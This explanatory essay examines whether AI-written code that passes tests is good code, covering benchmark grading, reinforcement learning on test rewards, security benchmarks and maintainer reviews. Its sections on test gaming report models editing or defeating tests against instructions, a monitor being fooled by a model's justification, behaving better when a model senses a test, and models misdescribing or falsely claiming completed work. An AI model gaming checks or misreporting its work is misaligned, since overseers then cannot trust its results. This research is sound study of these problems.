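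According to VentureBeat, the data company Datacurve reached a similar overall figure, finding that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but DeepSWE's design addresses some of the known problems. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, along with checks of what the program does rather than how the solution is written.

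A benchmark can be both too strict and too lenient. Suppose a model correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject 10 of those solutions and accept 5 of its 30 wrong ones. Its score is 65, which is 5 points too low, yet 5 of the 65 patches that passed are wrong. OpenAI's audits are therefore a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model codes badly, but they don't rebut Marcus's criticism, which is about the code that passes.

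### When the model writes its own tests

On SWE-bench, people wrote the tests and the model has no access to them. In everyday work, a coding agent often writes the tests along with the code, which makes passing them much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

An agent's own tests can still catch slips. If it types "greater than" instead of "less than", a test will probably fail because the code no longer does what the agent intended. The tests are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. An agent that takes midnight at the shop to be midnight everywhere will write tests based on the same assumption, and they will pass. An agent that missed the New Year case when it wrote `code_is_valid` could easily miss it again when choosing the test dates. The incomplete patches in the *SWE-ABS* sample, about a third of the total, look like faults of this kind.

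The agent can also fill in the expected answers by running its code and copying the output. The suite might then include a test that passes only if a code valid until 10 January is rejected on 20 December. That test will fail once someone fixes the function, and a later agent may undo the fix to make it pass again. All of this can happen without the agent deliberately gaming the tests.

Merz (2026), in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, describes a similar problem from experience. Merz, a former Meta engineer who now produces all code with AI, often saw agents write many tests for trivial functions that hardly need them. Their tests of whole features tended to repeat cases that existing tests covered, or to try only one type of user. As with the discount function, line coverage did not reveal the gaps. This is one person's account, and not a neutral one, since Merz suspects that being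 slower to adopt AI contributed to Merz's layoff from Meta.

Language models can write very good tests, however, and the studies of accepted patches relied on them. Model-written tests exposed weaknesses that the 93 developers who screened SWE-bench had missed. The tests that Li and colleagues kept made more than twice as many checks per task as the original developers' tests. But the model had the original developer's fix to work from. The researchers kept a test only if that fix passed it and a deliberately altered version failed, and they still had to discard 23% of the candidates because they were tied to one way of writing the solution.

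An agent working on a new feature has no such fix to compare with, so it needs another source for the expected answers. A person who knows the shop could supply a few, such as what should happen to a Christmas code on 20 December. That example would have exposed the function's fault, which the agent's three tests missed even though they ran every line.

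## How training on tests shapes the code

Marcus attributed weaknesses like the missed New Year case to next-word prediction, which is how language models are first trained. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and code through the model. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on many date comparisons, for example, the model gives a high probability to `last_day.year` as the continuation of `if today.year >`.

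This procedure never runs the code. The model learns what programmers tend to write, including their mistakes, and a line that fails only around New Year can be as probable as a correct one. If developers trained models only this way, Marcus's explanation would be hard to dispute.

### From likely code to passing code

They don't stop there. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, describe large-scale reinforcement learning as standard practice for improving leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on their abilities and risks, likewise describes further training after pretraining and includes a review of their behavior during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task and the training program adjusts it towards the ones that score well. For coding,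 one round looks roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as a bug report and the codebase it concerns.
2. The model makes several attempts, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. The program runs the tests on every attempt.
4. It gives each attempt a score, the reward. The simplest reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.
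5. It adjusts the model to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

If three of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it, and these differences set the direction and size of the adjustment. If all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from the task, however bad its code is.

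Two repairs of the shop's discount function show what this reward leaves out. The first is clean:

```python
def code_is_valid(today, last_day):
    return today <= last_day
```

The other is tangled. It turns both dates into text, removes the hyphens and compares the remaining digits one at a time:

```python
def code_is_valid(today, last_day):
    t = str(today).replace("-", "")
    e = str(last_day).replace("-", "")
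    ok = False
    for i in range(8):
        if t[i] != e[i]:
            ok = t[i] < e[i]
            break
        if i == 7:
            ok = True
    return ok
```

Both functions give the right answer for all 532,900 pairs of dates in 2026 and 2027, so both get a reward of 1, and more tests on dates would not tell them apart. They differ when the shop wants a flash sale that ends at noon and starts passing in times along with the dates. The clean function handles this without any change, but the tangled one reads only the eight digits of the date, so it keeps accepting the discount code until midnight.

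The reward is also the same for the faulty original as for either function if the only tests are the three that the original passed. As an invented example, suppose that before reinforcement learning, 50 of a model's 100 attempts are correct, 10 are wrong but pass the tests, and 40 fail. Running the tests is useful at this stage, because an attempt that passes has an 83% chance of being correct (50 of 60), compared with 50% for all attempts. Now suppose training makes all the passing attempts more likely in equal proportion until nothing fails. About 83 attempts in 100 are then correct, up from 50, but the other 17 are wrong and still pass. Tests that check the same things can no longer help the team find the wrong attempts, because every attempt passes.

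So Marcus's explanation is out of date as he worded it. A coding model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect which attempts scored well as well as what people tend to write. His explanation can be revised to point to the reward, which arguably makes it a better explanation of the gap he described, because a reward for passing tests favors exactly what the tests check. The problem also looks more fixable, because developers choose the reward, whereas a limit of next-word prediction would be much harder to remove.

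Many habits of AI-written code fit both explanations. The software architect who commented on Marcus's post complained that the AI was too willing to duplicate code instead of reusing it. Published code contains plenty of copying, so a next-word predictor would copy too. A reward for passing tests could have the same effect, because editing a shared function risks breaking the tests for other code that uses it, while adding a copy does not affect that code.

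### Passing without doing the task

Test gaming, which means making the tests pass without doing the task they were meant to check, is better evidence for telling the explanations apart. A model may edit the tests, recognize a particular test and return the expected answer, or change how the program compares values. Programmers publish little code like this, so imitation explains it poorly, but a reward for passing tests would encourage it wherever it works.

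*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. One version changed the expected answer in a single test, while the other kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. In the shop example, an altered test might require the function to reject, on 9 June, a code that is valid until 31 July.

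The agents could read and edit the tests and try again after a failure, but they were told not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the task. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so any pass counts as gaming the tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Gaming was much rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

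The models gamed the tests more often on tasks that were easier in their original form. This doesn't fit well with Marcus's view that models start to fail when a task goes beyond their training data, though easy tasks are not always familiar. Zhong and colleagues suggested that gaming a hard task may require a good understanding of the codebase.

On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate was as high as 92% with looser instructions and 1% with the strict ones. The loosest version told it to pass all the tests, which arguably invited the behavior. On SWE-bench tasks, looser wording raised its rate only from 54% to 66%, but letting it hand a faulty task to a person cut the rate to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the models solved.

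These swings suggest that much of the problem lies in what the models treat as the goal, since GPT-5 could do the right thing when the instructions spelled it out. However, the rates don't measure how common gaming is in everyday work, because none of these tasks could be passed honestly.

Models sometimes game tests even when an honest solution exists. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reran a multilingual version of SWE-bench with limits on access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. The drop was generally larger for newer models than for older ones, and smaller for OpenAI's GPT models. A copied fix may be good code but, like a remembered solution, it is weak evidence of what the model would do with a new bug.

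### Newer models and the problem of measuring them

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of the tasks without special instructions and 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In its September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task.

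*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, from November. The model cheated about 10% of the time on average across a set of tasks that made cheating tempting, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one of these tasks, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

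A low rate in a test may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognize tests. Anthropic found that in 43% of the transcripts from a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior, the model's internal activity linked a choice it made to treating the situation as a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The audit was not specific to coding, but its results are a reason to be cautious about falling rates of test gaming.

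### Four stages of one training run

All these rates come from models whose training had finished, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked at training more directly by comparing four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to know how far the model's behavior depended on what it believed the grader (the program that scores attempts) would reward.

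This is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the developers behaves like one that pursues a high score. The researchers therefore made the two goals conflict. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for another copy reversed these preferences. If the first copy wrote comprehensions much more often than the second, the model was following the grader.

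They did the same with the choice between single and double quotation marks, and with whether code should recover from errors or stop at once. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law, and compared these other parties with one another. They retrained 36 copies for each of the four stages and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences among the other parties changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises, where the model worked as an agent.

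They found a larger effect on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The gap was smaller for an early version, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

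The study is evidence that training on scores can do more than leave unchecked qualities to chance. It can also make a model's choices depend on what the model predicts will be checked. But the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning made o3's code worse. The researchers chose the three coding features because neither option is better, and a program with single quotation marks is no harder to maintain than one with double. A model that follows the grader would write cleaner code if it predicted that the grader rewarded cleanliness. The study also covers only one training run.

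The same paper describes a more direct case of training on tests going wrong. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained two openly available models on coding tasks and rewarded solutions that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. Redwood made them as examples of models that game their rewards, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. But they show that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to game them without being shown how. As a commercial example, Højmark and colleagues cited METR's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating METR had recorded for a public model in that setup.

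### Rewarding quality as well

If the reward is a large part of the problem, developers could reward more than passing. Suppose a grader gives each attempt a quality score *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward is 0.7 + 0.3*q* if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, however tidy the code is. If the clean and tangled discount functions both pass, with quality scores of 1 and 0.2, their rewards are 1.00 and 0.76, so training now favors the clean one. However, it is hard to get a quality score that developers can trust.

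One source is a rubric, a list of specific questions such as whether a change reuses the shop's existing pricing code. The benchmark FrontierCode already uses rubrics for evaluation, and a developer could use similar ones in training. But people have to write them, and like a test suite, a rubric covers only the problems its author foresaw.

A language model could judge quality more cheaply, but if its judgments set the reward, training could reinforce code that only looks good. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to detect gaming in attempts that had passed their impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, the task was to replace outdated names for database settings. Claude Opus 4.1 gave priority to the outdated names, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility.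 The monitor accepted that justification.

How easily an agent can change the code later would be a more direct measure. After an attempt passes, the training program could ask a second agent to build on it, perhaps by adding the flash sale, and base part of the reward on whether that agent succeeds and how much it has to rewrite. The clean discount function would do well because it needs no changes, and nobody would have to define tidiness in advance. But this would require many more runs per attempt, and follow-up tasks that resemble what real users ask for later. It might also favor code that is easy for an AI agent to change but hard for a person to understand.

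None of the experiments above trained a model with such a reward and then measured how maintainable its code was. The o3 results give some grounds for optimism, because the model adjusted details as small as its quotation marks to suit the grader it had read about. But they also suggest that a model that writes clean code because it expects a quality check might write messier code when it expects only tests.

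## Security: working code that can be attacked

Training a model on tests does little for security unless some of the tests imitate attacks, and ordinary tests rarely do. They check that code works when used as intended, but security depends on how it handles unintended uses. Code can therefore do everything its developers asked for and still contain a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit.

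### One database query, written two ways

Suppose the online shop lets customers without an account look up an order by typing the long random reference from their confirmation email. A coding agent writes this function, in which `db` is a connection to the shop's database:

```python
def find_order(db, reference):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE reference = '" + reference + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
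```

The function builds a query in SQL, a language for questioning databases, by joining pieces of text. Its two tests pass: a genuine reference returns the right order, and an unknown one returns nothing. Then an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a reference, and the query becomes:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE reference = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark in the attacker's text closes the reference, so the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every order in the shop. Security engineers call this attack SQL injection, and the standard repair is to put a placeholder in the query and send the customer's text separately:

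```python
def find_order(db, reference):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE reference = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (reference,)).fetchall()
```

Now the database treats whatever the customer types as a value to look for. The attack returns nothing, because no order has that reference. Both functions return the same results for genuine references, so only a test that includes an attack can reveal the difference.

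The discount function's New Year fault also depended on an untested input, but customers would have run into it by chance and complained. They would almost never trigger the injection by accident, because order references contain no quotation marks. An attacker deliberately looks for an input that triggers it, so years of trouble-free use are little evidence that the function is safe.

Some vulnerabilities don't affect the output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django. When an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a dummy calculation so that the refusal takes about the usual time. The agent's version refused immediately. Both versions give the same answer, but an attacker who times the replies can work out that certain usernames exist.

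### Two scores for each agent

The Django task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that gives each agent two scores. The functional score is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the ordinary tests, and the security score is the share on which it also passes a set of security tests. Scoring security alone would reward an agent for code that does nothing, since an attacker couldn't exploit it.

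The researchers started with more than 20,000 code changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects, then selected Python projects where the fix came with new tests. For each task, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and had a language model write a request describing only what the feature should do. They used the existing tests to check function and the tests added with the fix to check security. They kept a task only if the original human code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both.

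The first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, had 200 tasks from 108 projects. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 had the best functional score, 61%, but a security score of only 10.5%. On a revised set of 186 tasks, the same agent scored 57.0% for function and 11.8% for security, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

That percentage does not apply to AI-written code in general, because every task involves a feature where it is easy to introduce a vulnerability. It also can't show that AI does worse than people, because the researchers chose tasks where the human developers' original code worked but was insecure. That code would score 100% for function and 0% for security.

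Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which tested newer models in seven programming languages. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and made three tasks from each, asking the agent to write a function, a whole file or a large part of the codebase. The six agents had functional scores between 73.6% and 91.3%, but the best security score was 25.1%, for Claude Fable 5. The best agent produced working, secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so an agent that avoided a vulnerability in one task did not always avoid it in the others.

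The agents almost never avoided vulnerabilities that depended on an unstated policy. Arguably, this was partly because the requests were incomplete. An agent cannot always infer who should be allowed to see a record, although a careful engineer would ask.

### The newest scores

Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports a November 2026 test in which the agent wrote working code for 64.8% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 36.9%. So about 57% of its working solutions passed the security tests.

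Endor Labs, a security company, uses the original 200 SusVibes tasks but scores them differently. It excludes 21 tasks whose security tests are too strict, leaving 179. Agents can see the functional tests but not the security tests, and their instructions include a general request to follow good security practice.

Endor Labs also removes solutions that an agent copied. In an early run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the developers' fixes in the projects' saved history on 163 of the 200 tasks, which raised its security score from 1.5% to 64%. Endor Labs then restricted access to the history. A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data, and the company removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for this reason.

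A removed solution counts as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task without remembering the fix. This probably explains most of the difference between Fable 5.2's functional score and the 87.2% that Fable 5.1 achieved with far fewer removals.

Memorization helps with security in particular, because the memorized code is the repaired version. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives scores with and without memorized solutions. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 5's functional score by about 18 points and its security score by 14, so roughly three-quarters of the removed working solutions were secure, compared with 44% of the working solutions that remained.

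Endor Labs sells tools for checking AI-written code, so it benefits if coding agents look unsafe. Its rankings page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, ends by advertising one of these tools as what "your coding agent is missing". However, it scored Fable 5 at 19.6% for security, not far from the 25.1% that Wu and colleagues measured on different tasks, so the low scores are unlikely to be just a product of its methods.

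### Is the gap closing?

Endor Labs has tested many models on the same tasks. The last column below is the security score divided by the functional score, which gives the share of working code that was secure.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
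| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

The company's later results show agents getting better at writing secure code, although Compagna wrote in April that they were not. The gap between the functional and security scores hides this progress. It grew from 39 points for Sonnet 4 to 50 for Fable 5.1 because the functional score rose by more points than the security score, yet Fable 5.1's working code was about three times as likely to be secure as Sonnet 4's.

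*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of improvement, since none of Astra's solutions had to be removed. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6% for working code and 20.1% for code that was also secure. Astra scored about 14 points higher on both measures, and the share of working code that was secure rose from 30% to 42%.

Fable 5.2 had the same security score as Fable 5.1, though it took a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2. Fable 5.2's 57% in the last column is hard to compare with the other rows because so many of its solutions were removed. Compagna puts the uncertainty at 2 to 3 points, so small differences mean little. The software around the model can make a larger difference. Endor Labs measured a security score of about 19% for Fable 5 in Claude Code and just under 30% in Cursor.

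A secure solution can require checking how existing code works, as one of Fable 5.1's successes shows. The task was to make the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices, available over the network. The original developers had served the log as an ordinary file, which worked but let anyone on the network read it without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files, found that it bypassed the login check and used another method. No other agent that Endor Labs had tested solved this task securely.

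In 2025, the security company Veracode found no such progress. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) reports that Veracode gave more than 100 models coding tasks in four languages, and 45% of the resulting code contained a common web vulnerability. Newer and larger models wrote more code that worked, but their code was no more secure. Veracode tested earlier models, and each task had a known safe solution that the model could miss. Like the SusVibes results, the 45% figure applies to code where security is at stake. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites researchers who found a detectable weakness in about 12% of the files attributed to AI in public repositories, with the highest rates in Python.

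### Comparisons with human code

None of these scores includes a baseline from people doing the same tasks under the same conditions. Studies that do compare AI with people have reached conflicting results.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected human-written functions from open-source projects and had AI models write their own versions from the descriptions. This gave them 787,562 pairs. They checked both versions with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more of the severe warnings about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list.

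The AI functions were about half as long, so the models may have avoided some errors by leaving things out. A warning also does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code. The main comparison used older models, but the researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks chosen as especially prone to problems, and about a third of its solutions had security warnings.

The choice of tool can reverse the result. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of check to compared 7,223 AI-written C++ programs with 1,695 human-written ones for the same competition problems. Tools that detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs found violations in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. The odds of a violation were still about twice as high for the AI programs after the researchers adjusted for length and test results.

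Static analysis showed no such disadvantage for AI. The third check, bounded model checking, covers all possible inputs but follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations. It found faults more often in the human-written programs, although it gave a conclusive result for only 40% of all the programs.

The human programs in that study had an advantage because they had already been accepted in competitions. The AI programs came from three fairly small models that anyone can download, so the study provides little evidence about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. It does show why a single scan is a poor basis for judging whether AI-written code is safer than human code.

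In a Stanford experiment, also described by The AI Downside, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks than people without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. But the assistants of 2022 and 2023 were far weaker than today's agents.

Some evidence from everyday use is reassuring. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the AI agents' pull requests it examined caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities. But many of these changes probably don't involve security-sensitive code, and a change that fixes one vulnerability and adds another also counts as no net change.

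The evidence therefore supports Marcus's claim that working AI-written code is often insecure, at least in tasks where security matters. It does not show that the best current agents do worse than competent engineers.

### Asking for secure code

Asking for secure code helps, but how much depends on the model and on what the agent has already been told. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had three agents write web applications from scratch. A single sentence asking for good security practice made the code of all three substantially more secure. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that such prompts reduced vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%. The prompts were least reliable when the requested function itself conflicted with safe practice.

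On SusVibes, giving agents more detailed advice than a general security reminder helped little. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the security score of the agent using Claude Sonnet 4 from 11.8% to only 15.1%. Asking the agent to pick the likely weaknesses from a list raised the score to 14.5%, but its functional score fell from 57% to 50%, and some solutions that had been both working and secure no longer worked. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found the same trade-off when it gave models background information about relevant weaknesses.

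Better-worded instructions may recover some of the loss. *SecureForge* (2026) automatically improved an agent's standing instructions, which raised the share of code that was both working and secure by up to 13.5%. But Fable 5.2 scored 36.9% even when asked to follow good security practice, so a general reminder doesn't close the gap. Marcus warned novices in particular, and they are the least likely to know to ask for a placeholder in a database query.

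The surrounding code influences an agent as well as any reminder it is given. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill it in. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere included an important safety check, and in the other version that check was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was not. The average difference across five models was 35 percentage points.

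Asking the agents for secure code reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The experiment used only 20 tasks, and the effect was much smaller when the agents wrote web applications that did not depend on the existing code. Still, Marcus's explanation would predict that a system trained to continue text copies nearby patterns. People also copy from their own codebases, and the agents were often reproducing mistakes that people had made.

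### Finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Models can often detect vulnerabilities that they failed to avoid when writing code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. This kind of review could therefore catch many vulnerabilities before anyone merges the code, though the researchers did not measure how often agents would wrongly flag safe code.

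The same ability works on old code, including code that people wrote. Endor Labs describes a search involving Anthropic's Mythos model that found more than 6,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Independent researchers confirmed over 90% of the findings they checked. Partners in the project found more than 10,000 others in their own systems, but developers had fixed fewer than 5%.

Repair has therefore become the slower step, and AI companies are trying to automate it. Digital Applied's *GPT-5.5-Cyber & Codex Security* (2026) describes tools OpenAI released in June that find faults and write fixes. Endor Labs has since connected its products to OpenAI's program, so it earns money from AI repair as well as from warnings about AI-written code.

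If these tools become routine, a team could have safer software even though its agents still write vulnerable first drafts. But a fix protects the shop's customers only once the shop installs it. Until then, an attacker can use a similar model to look for the same fault.

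## Whether maintainers would accept the code

When deciding whether to merge a pull request, a maintainer has to weigh several properties of the change together, whereas a security scan or a test suite checks one at a time. Maintainers miss faults too, but their decision is probably the closest thing to a single measure of the qualities in Marcus's list. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had already passed their tests.

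### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR recruited four active maintainers of open-source projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the benchmark. The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether good work was failing the tests.

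The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections, and gave their main reason if they did not accept it. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. It did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, so a maintainer who distrusts AI could not reject a change just because a model wrote it.

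Some of the conditions favored the AI. METR deleted debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually insist on. But the projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers knew only that the changes had passed a set of tests.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and standards change over time. The maintainers rated about 85% of all the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones must have been close to acceptable.

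If maintainers turn down almost a third of changes that were good enough to merge, they have presumably turned down some good AI-written changes as well. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks. If they accept a mergeable change 68% of the time and never accept an unmergeable one, then

accepted share = 0.68 × mergeable share,

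so the mergeable share is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

The correction overstates the AI's mergeable share if maintainers sometimes accept bad work. If they accept one unmergeable change in ten, the same 34% would correspond to a mergeable share of only about 41%. The correction could also understate the share, because some maintainers may have accepted human changes because they recognized them from their own project's history. In that case 68% overstates how consistent maintainers are, and METR should have divided by a smaller number.

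Across the five models, about 56% of the attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers accepted about 21%, a raw gap of 34.9 percentage points. Correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency raises the acceptance rate to roughly 31%. METR puts the corrected gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

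These figures count every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and METR found only one where a valid solution had failed the tests. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI's audit the month before had found many more overly strict tests among the tasks its model struggled with. The finding about changes that passed doesn't depend on how the failed changes are counted.

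The result also held when METR relaxed the standard to accept any change the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't solve the problem. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The mildest category was code quality, for code that was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions.

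The mix of failures differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though many more of its attempts failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

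Functional errors alone probably can't explain the gap. The studies that rechecked accepted SWE-bench patches found that between one in twelve and one in five were wrong, well below the share that METR's maintainers would have rejected. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differed, but it suggests that maintainers rejected a good deal of working code.

METR also examined whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year, as one might expect if developers were training their models to pass tests. But with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed. METR called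 the evidence for a growing gap weak, which seems right.

### One attempt, and no chance to revise

The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor who uses an unfamiliar style usually gets a comment about it, fixes the code and has it merged. Many of the human-written changes had presumably already been revised this way. METR therefore did not present the result as an equal comparison between AI and people, or as a limit on what the models could do. It thought better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

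The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results predate the models that Brockman credited with the jump in December. The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

Larger changes may fare worse. METR (2025) had made a similar comparison on tasks where the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR's own staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and considered none ready to merge. The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the code.

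### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a score

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down in advance what they would require. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the resulting benchmark in June. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro because the agent is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would, though it does get the project's written guidelines on testing and style.

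Each task has a rubric of blockers and non-blockers. Blockers are requirements a maintainer would refuse to merge without, such as correct behavior or changes limited to the necessary files. Non-blockers cover qualities, such as readability, that would not necessarily hold up a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies.

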